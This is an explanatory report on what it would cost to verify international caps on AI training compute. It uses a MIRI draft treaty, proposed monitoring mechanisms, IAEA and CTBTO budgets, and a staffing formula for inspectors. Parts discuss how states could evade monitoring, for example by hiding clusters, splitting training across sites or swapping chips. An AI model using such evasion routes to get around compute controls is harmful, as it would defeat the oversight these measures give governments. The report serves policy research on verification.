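# What it would cost to verify international limits on AI computing power

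## What would be monitored and what kinds of cost arise

An international limit on AI computing power would be an agreement among states to cap the computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Verification would let each side check on the others. Inspectors would visit data centers, an agency would keep a register of specialized processors and their locations, and instruments at the sites would record how operators use the processors. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have developed proposals detailed enough that one can ask what verification would cost, who would pay for it, and how the cost compares with what companies already spend on data centers.

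The proposals start from computing power because it is the ingredient of AI that inspectors can count. Algorithms and data are files, which are easy to copy. AI chips, the processors built for training and running AI models (such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs or Google's TPUs), are expensive and draw a lot of electricity, and a leading model takes thousands of them. Few factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of plants that fabricate the most advanced ones below 20. Governments would like to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. Because more computation has tended to bring more capability, a cap on computation serves as a rough cap on capability, though it becomes less accurate as algorithms improve.

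A compute threshold puts a number on the cap. It limits the total count of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that go into training one model, and that total is a plain product:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak reached × seconds of training

### A strict regime on paper

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty based on such thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, and they concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The draft is a very good example of a strict regime because it specifies details such as notice periods and serial numbers.

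Under the draft, training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance notice and written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need neither. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had passed 10^24 by the middle of 2025. Almost all the world's AI chips would therefore be used to run existing models (inference), and the verifier (the state or international body doing the checking) would have to establish that they do little else.

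The draft measures hardware in "H100-equivalents", after the H100, an Nvidia data-center chip; newer chips count as several. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, must be in a declared site, meaning a data center that a party has reported to the verifier. A single current rack of 72 Nvidia chips exceeds this limit. The limit of 16 comes from the formula above. At half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an undeclared cluster of that size could do a little unmonitored training but would be poorly suited to a forbidden run.

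Parties would have 120 days to find their clusters, move them into declared sites and hand over a register of chip types, quantities, serial numbers and locations. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the agency's approval. A broken chip would count as working until the agency certified its destruction.

The companies or states that operate the declared sites would have to accept continuous checks. Permitted methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, features built into the chips, and re-computation checks, in which the verifier reruns a sample of declared work to see whether it gives the declared result. The rule that could cost the most is that chips must be switched off, and verified to stay off, wherever the agency judges that the available methods cannot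 give enough assurance. If monitoring technology falls short, the operator therefore loses the use of its chips, and the other side does not have to accept the risk of leaving them running.

### Known sites and hidden ones

Verification has two jobs here, and they cost money in quite different ways.

One task is to check that the listed chips are present at the declared sites and are used only as the agreement permits. By the formula, at the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in just under three hours. A thousand of those chips, one percent of the site, would take about twelve days. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, since real training runs lose some efficiency at large scale and newer chips are faster, but they rule out relying on an annual inspection. The verifier needs a continuous account of nearly all the chip-hours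 at the site, so its costs grow with the number of sites and, for some methods, with the number of chips.

Verifiers would also have to rule out undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues consider centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide and think intelligence services could probably find those with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Small hidden sites matter more as methods for spreading one training run over many distant locations improve. Scher and Thiergart consider a state that splits 100,000 chips among 20 buildings, and argue that a determined government would pay for this even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. With 5,000 H100s each, the buildings would draw about 6 megawatts apiece, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and about 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.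 For this reason, they would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for buildings.

Unlike counting the chips in a known hall, searching for hidden halls has no definite end, because inspectors can't be sure that none remain. Each extra million dollars spent on the search buys a bit more confidence. The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours, and relies on whistleblowers and national intelligence services for leads.

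Both jobs also get harder with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the smallest cluster worth monitoring shrinks by the same factor, and a regime with fixed thresholds gradually becomes less effective. They propose also restricting research on better algorithms, which would require its own inspectors and interviews. If some of that research continues anyway, monitoring has to cover smaller clusters each year, which raises its cost.

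### Five kinds of cost

The cost of verifying a limit is separate from the cost of the limit itself. If a treaty forbids a training run, the lost value of the model is a cost of the limit, and it would arise even if every party were honest. Verification costs are the additional costs that arise because the parties don't trust each other. They fall into five kinds, some upfront (paid once) and some annual.

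The agency's budget is the most visible cost. It covers salaries, travel, the chip register, laboratories and secure communications. Under the MIRI draft, members of the treaty's Executive Council fund the regular budget through assessed contributions. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, so they would initially pay for all of it. Governments would also spend money outside this budget. Each party has to locate its own chips, and the draft has the United States and China use their intelligence services to run their own verification efforts in addition to the agency's. This spending would come from national budgets, and much of it would be classified.

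The sites would also need cameras, seals, power meters, and network taps, which copy data traffic from a cable so that someone can check it. Most of this is an upfront cost, with replacements later. The draft's articles on declared sites contain no rule on who pays. An operator could pay as a condition of doing business, a government could reimburse the operator, or the agency could buy the equipment itself. The choice doesn't change the total cost by much, but it does affect trust. Scher and Thiergart expect that international inspectors would want to install their own cameras.

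Research and development is a separate cost because much of the equipment does not yet exist in a form that would withstand tampering by a government. Scher and Thiergart judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of work before anyone could use them. In the MIRI draft, the agency leads this work and the parties support it, so taxpayers would probably pay for this too. Unlike the cost of cameras, the cost of developing a secure chip design is about the same whether ten data centers use it or a thousand.

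Verification also has a cost in lost computing capacity. Re-computation checks occupy chips that could be doing paid work, limits on the links between chips slow some tasks down, and chips that operators have to switch off earn nothing as they age. Operators bear this cost first and pass on what they can to their customers. It is easy to overlook because it appears in no public budget, but it could exceed the other costs, since the chips are worth so much.

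Nobody can put a defensible dollar figure on the cost of leaked secrets. An inspector who can confirm what a chip is doing may also learn how a company trains its models, or what a defense ministry uses its computers for. Scher and Thiergart suppose that in some futures a government would guard the code and weights of its best models as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. The operator, its home state, or both would bear the loss. Its size depends on whether a leak happens, who receives the secret, and how long the secret stays useful, which they note may be only months or a couple of years when AI is advancing quickly.

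Part of the cost of exposing secrets does appear elsewhere in the accounts, as spending on prevention. Scher and Thiergart discuss a specially secured data center, trusted by all sides, for re-running sensitive work, and inspectors who live on site with restricted contact with their home countries. The MIRI draft would give sensitive facilities more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. All of these measures cost money and protect secrets. Conversely, giving up some secrecy can save money because, as Scher and Thiergart stress, physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Letting inspectors see everything would be the cheapest way to verify limits and probably the least acceptable. Anyone using a low estimate for an inspectorate should therefore check how much access it assumes.

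### What the published estimates contain

Nobody appears to have published a complete budget for an AI inspectorate. The MIRI draft specifies who would pay for the agency's regular budget but not how large it would be. Existing estimates cover only single components, and those in the older literature barely qualify as estimates.

Scher and Thiergart rate feasibility and development time for nearly all of the dozens of mechanisms they cover. They discuss implementation cost for only four, mostly in words rather than numbers.

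Inference classifiers are the only one of the four with a numerical cost estimate. These programs check a running model's inputs and outputs and flag prohibited content. Scher and Thiergart think a classifier could likely run for less than 10 percent of the cost of running the model. They don't show how they derived this figure, but it is consistent with their observation that AI companies already have their own reasons to make such filters cheap.

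Limits on the links between chips would divide a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections, about one megabit per second in Scher and Thiergart's worked example, can easily carry text but not the far larger flows of data that training requires. Scher and Thiergart expect "some costs" for inspectors and a small cost for developing the hardware, but they warn that extra physical security could be expensive. The limits would also be costly if they blocked the generation of images and video.

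A third method would give inspectors temporary access to an operator's code, so that they can record how much power the chips draw during approved work and later spot deviations from that pattern. The short note describing this method says the measuring equipment could be "somewhat expensive" and take months to years to mass-produce. It also describes code access in general as "extremely costly", but this evidently refers to secrecy rather than money, so the two costs can't be added together.

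The last of the four, training AI models to refuse to help violate the agreement, would add almost nothing to running costs. It is also the least certain to work, with an estimated development time of "1-100? years".

Scher and Thiergart's feasibility ratings give a little information about cost. A rating of "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year, which puts an upper bound of 200 person-years on developing each mechanism with that rating. This estimate doesn't cover deployment, which they say could take thousands of people. It also assumes a political effort on the scale of the American response to the September 11 attacks. They call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings.

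Later engineering notes on network taps are easier to work with because they state the cost as a percentage of the data center's construction cost. Calculating a total from that percentage still requires knowing the construction cost, just as estimates per chip or per site require knowing the number of chips or sites.

### A reference case

*Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), by the Columbia Business School economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, provides the best-documented cost base. It prices a representative AI campus that draws 200 megawatts at about $8.2 billion. Computing equipment accounts for $5.6 billion of that, or about two-thirds, the building and its installations for $2.2 billion, and additional power infrastructure for $0.4 billion. At that rate, a gigawatt of capacity would cost about $41 billion.

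The reference case is a hypothetical agreement that covers 200 such campuses, all of them declared. Together they draw 40 gigawatts and represent $1.64 trillion of assets. If each AI chip accounts for roughly 2 kilowatts, including its share of servers, networking and cooling, the campuses hold 20 million chips.

| | One site | All 200 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 200 megawatts | 40 gigawatts |
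| AI chips | 100,000 | 20 million |
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | $1.12 trillion |
| Building and installations | $2.2 billion | $440 billion |
| Power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | $80 billion |
| All assets | $8.2 billion | $1.64 trillion |
| One percent of all assets | $82 million | $16.4 billion |

The bottom row shows how small percentages become large amounts. Equipment that adds 1 percent to the cost of a data center would add $16.4 billion across the reference case. If Scher and Thiergart's ceiling of 10 percent for inference classifiers applied to all the work at these sites, the classifiers would take up as much as 4 gigawatts.

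This is close to the real world on chips, at least for the middle of 2026. The New York Times, citing the research group Epoch AI, reported in late July that data centers held about 20 million AI chips and that the number was expected to double roughly every nine months. The chip-industry newsletter *Weekly* reproduced the passage. If that trend held, the count in early December 2026 is closer to 28 million.

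The reference case's 40 gigawatts is also about what the world's entire stock of AI chips would need in 2026. Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, multiplying the chips' rated power by 2.5 to allow for servers, cooling and other overhead. The multiplier is a judgment call. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* documentation uses a factor of roughly two, which would lower the total to 24 gigawatts. Either way, a fleet that grows this fast would have reached 40 gigawatts at some point in 2026. The reference case therefore implicitly assumes that every important country has joined. For comparison, OpenAI's entire fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, enough to fill nine or ten of the 200 sites.

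The figure of 2 kilowatts per chip is a compromise between hardware generations, since real data centers hold a mixture. Van Nieuwerburgh's campus holds about 1,170 of the newest Nvidia racks with 72 chips each, or about 84,000 chips at 2.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the reference case would have only 16.8 million chips. Scher and Thiergart describe 5,000 H100s at 6 megawatts, or 1.2 kilowatts each, and if all the chips were H100s, the reference case would have 33 million. The difference matters for anything priced by the chip, such as a tamper-proof enclosure, but hardly affects costs expressed as a share of assets.

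The number of sites is the least realistic part, because real data centers vary widely in size. Thirteen large American ones held about 2.5 million of the world's roughly 15 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, an average of about 190,000 each. Many others are much smaller. The database of GPU clusters and supercomputers listed on Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page had more than 500 entries in March 2026, and a rule covering clusters of 16 or more H100s would include many too small for anyone to have catalogued.

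Getting to two hundred equal sites would first require a good deal of consolidation. The MIRI draft lets the agency order a party to gather its chips into fewer places. Scher and Thiergart mention a lucky case in which only the 50 largest data centers in the world need monitoring, but think it more likely that monitoring will have to cover many more. For a strict regime, any per-site cost, such as a team of resident inspectors, is therefore probably too low in the reference case.

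Estimates of the price per gigawatt also differ. Epoch AI (2025) gave $29 billion as typical in November 2025, while The Information reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it at up to $50 billion. At those prices, the 40 gigawatts would be worth $1.16 trillion or up to $2 trillion. Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion lies between them and is itemized, so costs that apply only to the computing equipment can be calculated separately.

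The other point of comparison is capital spending, the money that companies put each year into long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. By Van Nieuwerburgh's count, the five largest American spenders (Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet) together spent about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion, more than the cash their operations bring in. These totals include some spending unrelated to AI and leave out all other companies, including every Chinese one. At the projected 2026 rate, the five would need about two years to pay for everything in the reference case.

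An upfront cost, such as fitting network taps to every existing site, is best compared with the $1.64 trillion of assets. Inspectors' salaries recur, so they are best compared with the $800 billion a year, of which one percent is $8 billion. The same applies to the yearly share of any upfront cost that is spread over the equipment's working life.

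## What the IAEA and the CTBTO spend and what they get for it

Two international bodies in Vienna already do some of the kinds of work an AI inspectorate would do. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from power plants, laboratories and fuel factories to weapons. It does most of the fieldwork for these checks, called safeguards, at sites that states have declared. The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions, which could happen anywhere. Both bodies publish their budgets, which give real costs for tasks that the AI proposals mostly describe without figures.

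The IAEA and the CTBTO both budget at a fixed rate of €1 to $1, and the figures here use that rate. If the euro trades at $1.15, each euro amount is worth 15 percent more in dollars than shown.

### The IAEA's safeguards budget

The IAEA planned for total resources of €758.9 million in 2026 (*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027*, 2025). Most of that funds work other than inspections, including reactor safety, cancer treatment and food. The regular budget, which member states pay in assessed shares, is €442.1 million. Nuclear verification receives €171.4 million of this, or 39 percent of the operating part.

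The IAEA hopes donors will fund another €51.3 million of verification work for 2026 that its regular budget does not cover. About €11 million of this is for capital investment. Verification would cost €223.7 million in total, including this work and €1 million of capital investment from the regular budget, and donations would pay for nearly a quarter of it.

Even this leaves out some overhead. The regular budget lists management and administration separately, at €94.6 million, although inspectors rely on them too. Dividing that sum among the other programs in proportion to their size gives verification a share of about €47 million. An AI agency that didn't share a headquarters would have to pay for all of its overhead.

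Salaries and benefits make up 74 percent of the IAEA's operating budget. Its safeguards department had around 870 staff in 2022 and 848 in 2023. In 2022, the IAEA counted a core group of about 275 inspectors whom it regularly sent into the field. For each of them, roughly two other staff members did work such as analyzing samples, reading satellite images, maintaining cameras or comparing a state's declarations with the other evidence.

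Member states agreed to keep the agency's budget at the same nominal level in 2026 as in 2025, although the agency's own formula gave a price adjustment of 3.8 percent a year. This cut €51 million from the proposed budget for 2026 and 2027. The draft update for 2027 again has no nominal growth, according to the *Statement during the Informal Meeting of the Programme and Budget Committee* (2026) by the G-77 and China, a large group of developing countries.

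Some members also pay late. In a statement on the agency's 2025 accounts, the EU put unpaid contributions to the regular budget at €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessment. The EU warned in another statement of a "looming liquidity crisis" because more than half of the members, including some of the largest contributors, had not yet paid. The IAEA spreads this risk across 180 members, but the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would begin with only two, so one late payment could stop the inspections.

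### Cost per facility, inspection and day

The figures for 2023 are the easiest to turn into unit costs, because the IAEA published spending and activity for its safeguards department side by side. The department had €162 million from the regular budget and €28 million in voluntary contributions, €190 million in all. Dividing these sums by each count of activity gives the following averages.

| Unit | Number in 2023 | Regular budget only | With voluntary money |
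|---|---|---|---|
| Facility or other location | 1,367 | €119,000 | €139,000 |
| In-field verification | 3,136 | €52,000 | €61,000 |
| Day in the field | 14,302 | €11,300 | €13,300 |
| Staff member | 848 | €191,000 | €224,000 |
| Significant quantity of nuclear material | 235,939 | €690 | €810 |

The average site received 2.3 verification visits in the year, of four to five days each. The IAEA counts the calendar days that inspectors spent at the sites, so if the core group still numbered about 275, each inspector averaged about 52 days at the sites that year.

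The average cost of a day in the field, more than €13,000, covers much more than the inspector's day. In 2023 it also paid for work on 1,768 commercial satellite images and more than 1,100 samples, and for the upkeep of 1,376 surveillance cameras. One extra day at a plant that inspectors already visit would therefore cost far less than the average, and halving the number of visits would save much less than half the budget. The averages are more useful for estimating the cost of a complete inspectorate than the cost of making an existing one slightly larger.

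The averages also combine very different sites. The 1,367 sites include "locations outside facilities", which hold only small amounts of nuclear material and need little attention, so inspecting a large fuel plant must cost many times the average.

A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. Safeguarding that amount for a year cost about €810. This is low because much of the material stays in place for long periods, and inspectors can use seals or cameras to monitor it between visits. They verified about 26,000 seals in 2023. For the same reason, the cost of safeguards depends more on the number of sites with nuclear material, and how the material is used there, than on the total tonnage.

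At the average of €139,000 per site, safeguards for AI at the 200 sites of the reference case would cost about €28 million a year. This is too low to be a serious estimate, because it would pay for only ten days of presence per site each year.

### What the inspections establish

The IAEA uses safeguards to reach a formal conclusion about each state. For 2023, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 74 states. For another 107, it could conclude this only about the material they had declared. The remaining eight had agreements covering only particular facilities or items.

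An AI agreement would create two similar verification jobs. Accounting for declared material resembles checking declared data centers, while the broader conclusion also requires the agency to be satisfied that nothing is hidden, which resembles looking for undeclared ones. To reach the broader conclusion, the agency needs an additional protocol, a legal agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more locations, but this isn't always enough. Of the 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in 2024, 75 received the broader conclusion. In 61 others, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was any undeclared material or activity.

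More money would not remove all of these gaps, because states decide how much access inspectors get. The number of states for which the agency reached any conclusion fell from 189 in 2023 to 175 in 2024. In 2024 it drew none for 15 states with little or no nuclear material, because they still used a treaty text, standardized in 1974, that limits what inspectors may do. Iran is a far more serious case. The IAEA (2026) told its governing board in June that only a "verifiable diplomatic agreement" could resolve the dispute over the country's nuclear program, and offered its inspectors to support one.

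### The test-ban network

The test-ban treaty opened for signature in 1996 and has 187 signatories, but it is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 listed states and lacks it from nine, including the United States, China and Russia. The preparatory commission has nevertheless built most of the monitoring system and operates it provisionally.

The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, or $139.3 million at the accounting rate, the same total as in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). At the end of 2025 it had 325 fixed-term staff, of whom 218 worked on verification. Of these, 103 worked in the division that processes the data, 78 looked after the sensor network and 33 prepared for on-site inspections. The inspection staff have not yet conducted a real inspection under the treaty because it is not in force. In 2026 they planned a large field exercise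 in Namibia, the first of its kind since 2014.

The complete network will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations detect vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations detect radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 307 of the 337 facilities (293 stations and 14 laboratories) as meeting its technical standards.

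The 2026 budget works out to $413,000 for each of the 337 facilities. Actual spending in 2025, which was $158 million, is a better basis because it includes money from outside that year's budget, such as earlier surpluses. Separating out the Capital Investment Fund roughly divides this spending into building and running costs.

| Spending in 2025 | Total | Per certified facility |
|---|---|---|
| Capital Investment Fund | $23.5 million | $77,000 |
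| All other funds | $134.4 million | $438,000 |
| Total | $158.0 million | $515,000 |

The division is approximate, because other funds may also have paid for some equipment. The first row also doesn't show what it cost to build the network, which the commission has paid for gradually since 1997. A rough upper limit comes from assuming that all 29 yearly budgets from 1997 to 2025 were as large as the one for 2025, which gives a total of about $4 billion, or $12 million per facility. That total would also cover operations, data analysis and administration, so the commission's own construction costs must be well below it. Contributions by host countries would be extra.

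The CTBTO is probably spending too little on running its monitoring network. It has extended the life of major equipment and put off replacing it, but warns that this cannot continue once equipment has outlived its usefulness. Over 130 stations needed maintenance or technical support in 2025. Signatories let the CTBTO keep $12.4 million of a $26.1 million cash surplus that they could have reclaimed, and $9.9 million of the amount it kept went toward sustaining the network. The budget for a network of data center monitors should include replacements from the start.

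A CTBTO facility thus costs three to four times as much per year as an average site under IAEA safeguards. Part of the gap arises because the CTBTO figure includes all of the organization's overhead, including diplomacy and training. The rest pays for instruments that run all the time, often in remote places.

The network is good value because the waves from an underground explosion travel very far, so 321 stations can cover the whole planet, however many places a state might choose for a test. Training an AI model does not produce a comparable signal. A data center uses a lot of power and gives off heat, but it also does this when running permitted work. The CTBTO's budget is therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding hidden data centers, though it is a somewhat better guide to the cost of keeping hundreds of scattered instruments working.

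### Costs that fall on others

The IAEA relies heavily on help that does not pass through its budget. Its inspectors send samples to the agency's own laboratories near Vienna and to a wider network that includes 26 qualified laboratories in 13 countries and the European Commission, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Member states also run support programs that develop equipment and methods. Germany's program delivered software for a new handheld radiation detector. Specialists from 13 countries and the European Commission helped work out how long a state would need to make bomb material in secret. National authorities have also supplied surveillance cameras for equipment they share with the agency.

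States and plant operators bear the most routine cost. Each state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, and plants must supply the measurements and records and make staff available when inspectors arrive. The full cost of nuclear safeguards would include this work as well as the €190 million.

In 2025, 13 states gave the CTBTO money or help in kind, including experts who worked at no charge to it. An EU grant helped support some of the seismic stations. The CTBTO had contracts for testing or operating 151 of the network's stations, about half of those certified, so its own payments do not cover the whole cost of operating the network. Host countries may also forgo revenue, because their agreements with the CTBTO exempt it from taxes and customs duties.

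An annual budget can understate what international staff cost. The IAEA pays for its retired officials' health insurance as the bills arrive and has set no money aside for it. At the end of 2023, it owed €409 million in expected future costs, almost as much as its regular budget for a year. That figure covers the whole agency, not only the inspectors.

National intelligence is the hardest item to price. Governments watch each other with satellites, intercepted signals and their own seismic sensors, and some arms-control treaties expressly protect this surveillance. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari found ten treaty clauses that forbid interference with it and seven that forbid concealment from it, all in bilateral treaties. They expect that some monitoring of AI computing would also remain in national hands.

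### Remote monitoring in earlier treaties

Those counts come from a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre that covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used it during a two-day research event in April 2026 to study how the choice of inspectors is related to other features of a treaty. They separated cases in which the parties inspect each other from those in which an institution inspects them, whether the treaty created that institution or it already existed.

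Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom the parties send to each other. Institutions also accounted for 47.4 percent of the inspector arrangements in treaties with many members, against 4.9 percent in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a multilateral AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring and use on-site inspections to follow up anomalies and make routine visits to the most important sites.

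The finding is suggestive, but it is weak evidence for a cost estimate. The article gives the ratio without the two rates used to calculate it, and dividing the 99 mechanisms by type of inspector leaves small groups. Two cases out of 41, for example, would give the 4.9 percent. With numbers this small, reclassifying two or three mechanisms could change the ratio a lot.

The type of object inspected may explain this difference as much as the type of inspector. Institutions such as the IAEA watch industrial sites that operate for decades, which suits cameras and seals, while many bilateral treaties limited weapons that inspectors could count. The database also does not show that remote monitoring saves money, because it records the mechanisms in each treaty but not their cost.

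People can also carry out continuous monitoring. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years.

In 2023 the IAEA received data remotely from 165 facilities, only 12 percent of the places under safeguards. These remote links save work by letting the agency take inventory of its installed equipment without sending someone to the site. Software that recognizes objects in surveillance images has substantially cut the time inspectors spend reviewing them, and the agency has approved it for seven facilities in Canada. But people still have to install and repair the cameras and investigate what they record.

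### Data centers compared with reactors

The difference between nuclear and AI verification that matters most for the budget is how quickly a state could break the limits. The IAEA classifies the possible routes to bomb material by how long a state would need to complete them, including "near term" (two years or less) and "long term" (five years or more). Inspectors visit more often where the route is short or the material is especially sensitive, but at many sites a few visits a year give useful warning. A forbidden training run at a large data center might take only hours, and visits at the IAEA's average frequency, about one every five months, would almost certainly miss it. An AI verifier would therefore have to pay for continuous monitoring at nearly every large site, while the IAEA can reserve it for the places that need it most.

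AI hardware also changes much faster than nuclear plants do. In 2024, Sweden gave the IAEA the final conceptual design of its plant for packaging spent nuclear fuel. Sweden expects construction to begin in 2028, so the IAEA has years to work out which instruments it will need. In Japan, the IAEA is preparing automatic measuring systems for a fuel factory that is still under construction. If the number of AI chips kept doubling every nine months, it would grow about fortyfold in the four years from 2024 to 2028.

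Fast turnover raises the annual cost of monitoring equipment even if the purchase price stays the same. A device that costs $10 million and lasts ten years costs $1 million a year. If new generations of servers make it useless after four years, it costs $2.5 million a year. Each generation may also require new tests to make sure nobody can falsify the device's results. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the inspection rules for chemical weapons have largely held since 1997, while AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. An AI agency would therefore need a permanent research staff, and would have to recruit from an industry that pays engineers several times what international inspectors earn.

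Nuclear plants have commercial secrets too, but at a data center the record of what the chips did is often both the evidence the verifier needs and the secret the operator wants to protect. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that states need transparency to trust an arms agreement but that it can also expose their weaknesses. Daley thinks AI makes this worse, because better analytical tools let the verifier detect more violations and also infer more secrets from the same data. Operators may then demand that the verifier collect less data, which leaves more uncertainty and creates pressure for further checks.

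How much uncertainty to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley notes, neither number came from a technical calculation. Each reflected how much doubt the government was willing to accept. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. A budget for AI inspections would depend on a similar bargain, and engineers could estimate the cost of each option but couldn't say which one the parties would choose.

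Software also makes AI computing harder to verify than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and measure the material and check the results against the accounts to see whether any is missing. A chip looks the same whether it was used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and an operator can switch between the two by loading different software. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that inspectors of AI would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than establishing whether a banned substance is present. A compute threshold avoids that judgment, but the verifier still has to know which operations were part of training.

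Inspecting after a training run has finished would not help much either. The IAEA took 600 environmental samples in 2023 because tiny particles can reveal nuclear work that a state did not declare. A training run may leave no such residue on the chips. If the verifier's instruments were not recording during the run, the verifier would have to rely on the operator's own logs.

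## Inspectors and auditors at declared data centers

Governments could hire inspectors before most of the more advanced monitoring equipment exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable today, but labor-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. The cost depends mostly on how much time inspectors spend at each site, which depends on what they are supposed to find.

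### What a team would do on site

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists the main tasks for inspectors. They would compare the identifiers on the chips with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, and confirm that the site's total computing power stays under the agreed limit. They would also check the site's security and read its activity logs and records of large training runs. Chemical plant inspectors already work in a similar order, starting with a tour, then drawing up a detailed plan, inspecting the plant and reviewing its records.

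A site in the reference case has 100,000 chips, too many to check one by one in a short visit, so Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a random sample. How large it must be depends on how many missing chips would matter. A thousand H100s could pass the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in about twelve days, so inspectors would want to notice if someone had removed or swapped 1 percent of the chips. If they pick n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one of the affected positions is roughly

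chance of detection = 1 − 0.99^n

A random sample of 300 chips has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 1,000 affected chips. If two inspectors need five minutes to reach each chip, read its identifier and look it over, the sample takes them 25 hours, or about three working days. If only 100 chips were affected, they would need to sample almost 3,000, which would take them six weeks. The method also depends on identifiers being hard to copy, and Scher and Thiergart don't trust ordinary serial numbers for this.

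Meanwhile, the rest of the team would service the cameras and check seals and cabling. If the agreement limits the links between groups of chips, the team would also have to check that the operator has not added faster ones. Scher and Thiergart also propose comparing the site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. This is quick but imprecise, since 1,000 hidden chips would add only about 2 megawatts at a 200-megawatt site. The comparison gets harder if the site mixes old and new chips or also runs ordinary servers.

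Inspectors can also interview staff, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists among six largely independent ways to check compliance. Interviews need little preparation, but their success depends on whether the people hiding a violation can lie convincingly. According to Wasil and colleagues, regular in-person interviews would also give employees a chance to report a violation even if their state blocked them from contacting the verifier.

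### The staffing formula

Two multiplications turn a schedule of visits into a budget:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × team size × days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

annual cost = inspectors × support factor × cost per employee

Field days are the days an inspector spends at sites each year. The support factor is the total number of employees per inspector, so a factor of three means each inspector has two colleagues who review images, maintain equipment or run the office.

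Suppose four inspectors visit each of the 200 sites in the reference case four times a year, for five days each time. The visits take 16,000 inspector-days a year. At 100 field days per inspector, the agency needs 160 inspectors, and a support factor of three brings the total staff to 480. If each employee costs $400,000 a year, including travel and overhead, the total is $192 million a year, or just under $1 million per site.

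Quarterly visits leave each site without inspectors for about 86 days at a time. To close these gaps, the agency could keep two inspectors on duty at each site around the clock, perhaps one from each side. With three shifts a day, each site would have 2,190 inspector shifts to fill a year. One person can work about 220, so each site needs ten inspectors and the 200 sites need 2,000. With the same support factor and cost per employee, the agency would have 6,000 employees and spend $2.4 billion a year, or $12 million per site.

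Arms-control treaties have used both inspection visits and continuous monitoring. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, according to Scher and colleagues, and provided for continuous monitoring of some facilities. Its successor, New START, allowed 18 inspections a year. The reference case has 800 visits a year, far more than either treaty needed but about a quarter of the number the IAEA carried out in 2023.

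### Checking the assumptions against real inspectorates

The assumption of 100 field days is optimistic. IAEA inspectors averaged about 52 in 2023, and at that rate the quarterly visits would take 308 inspectors and cost $369 million.

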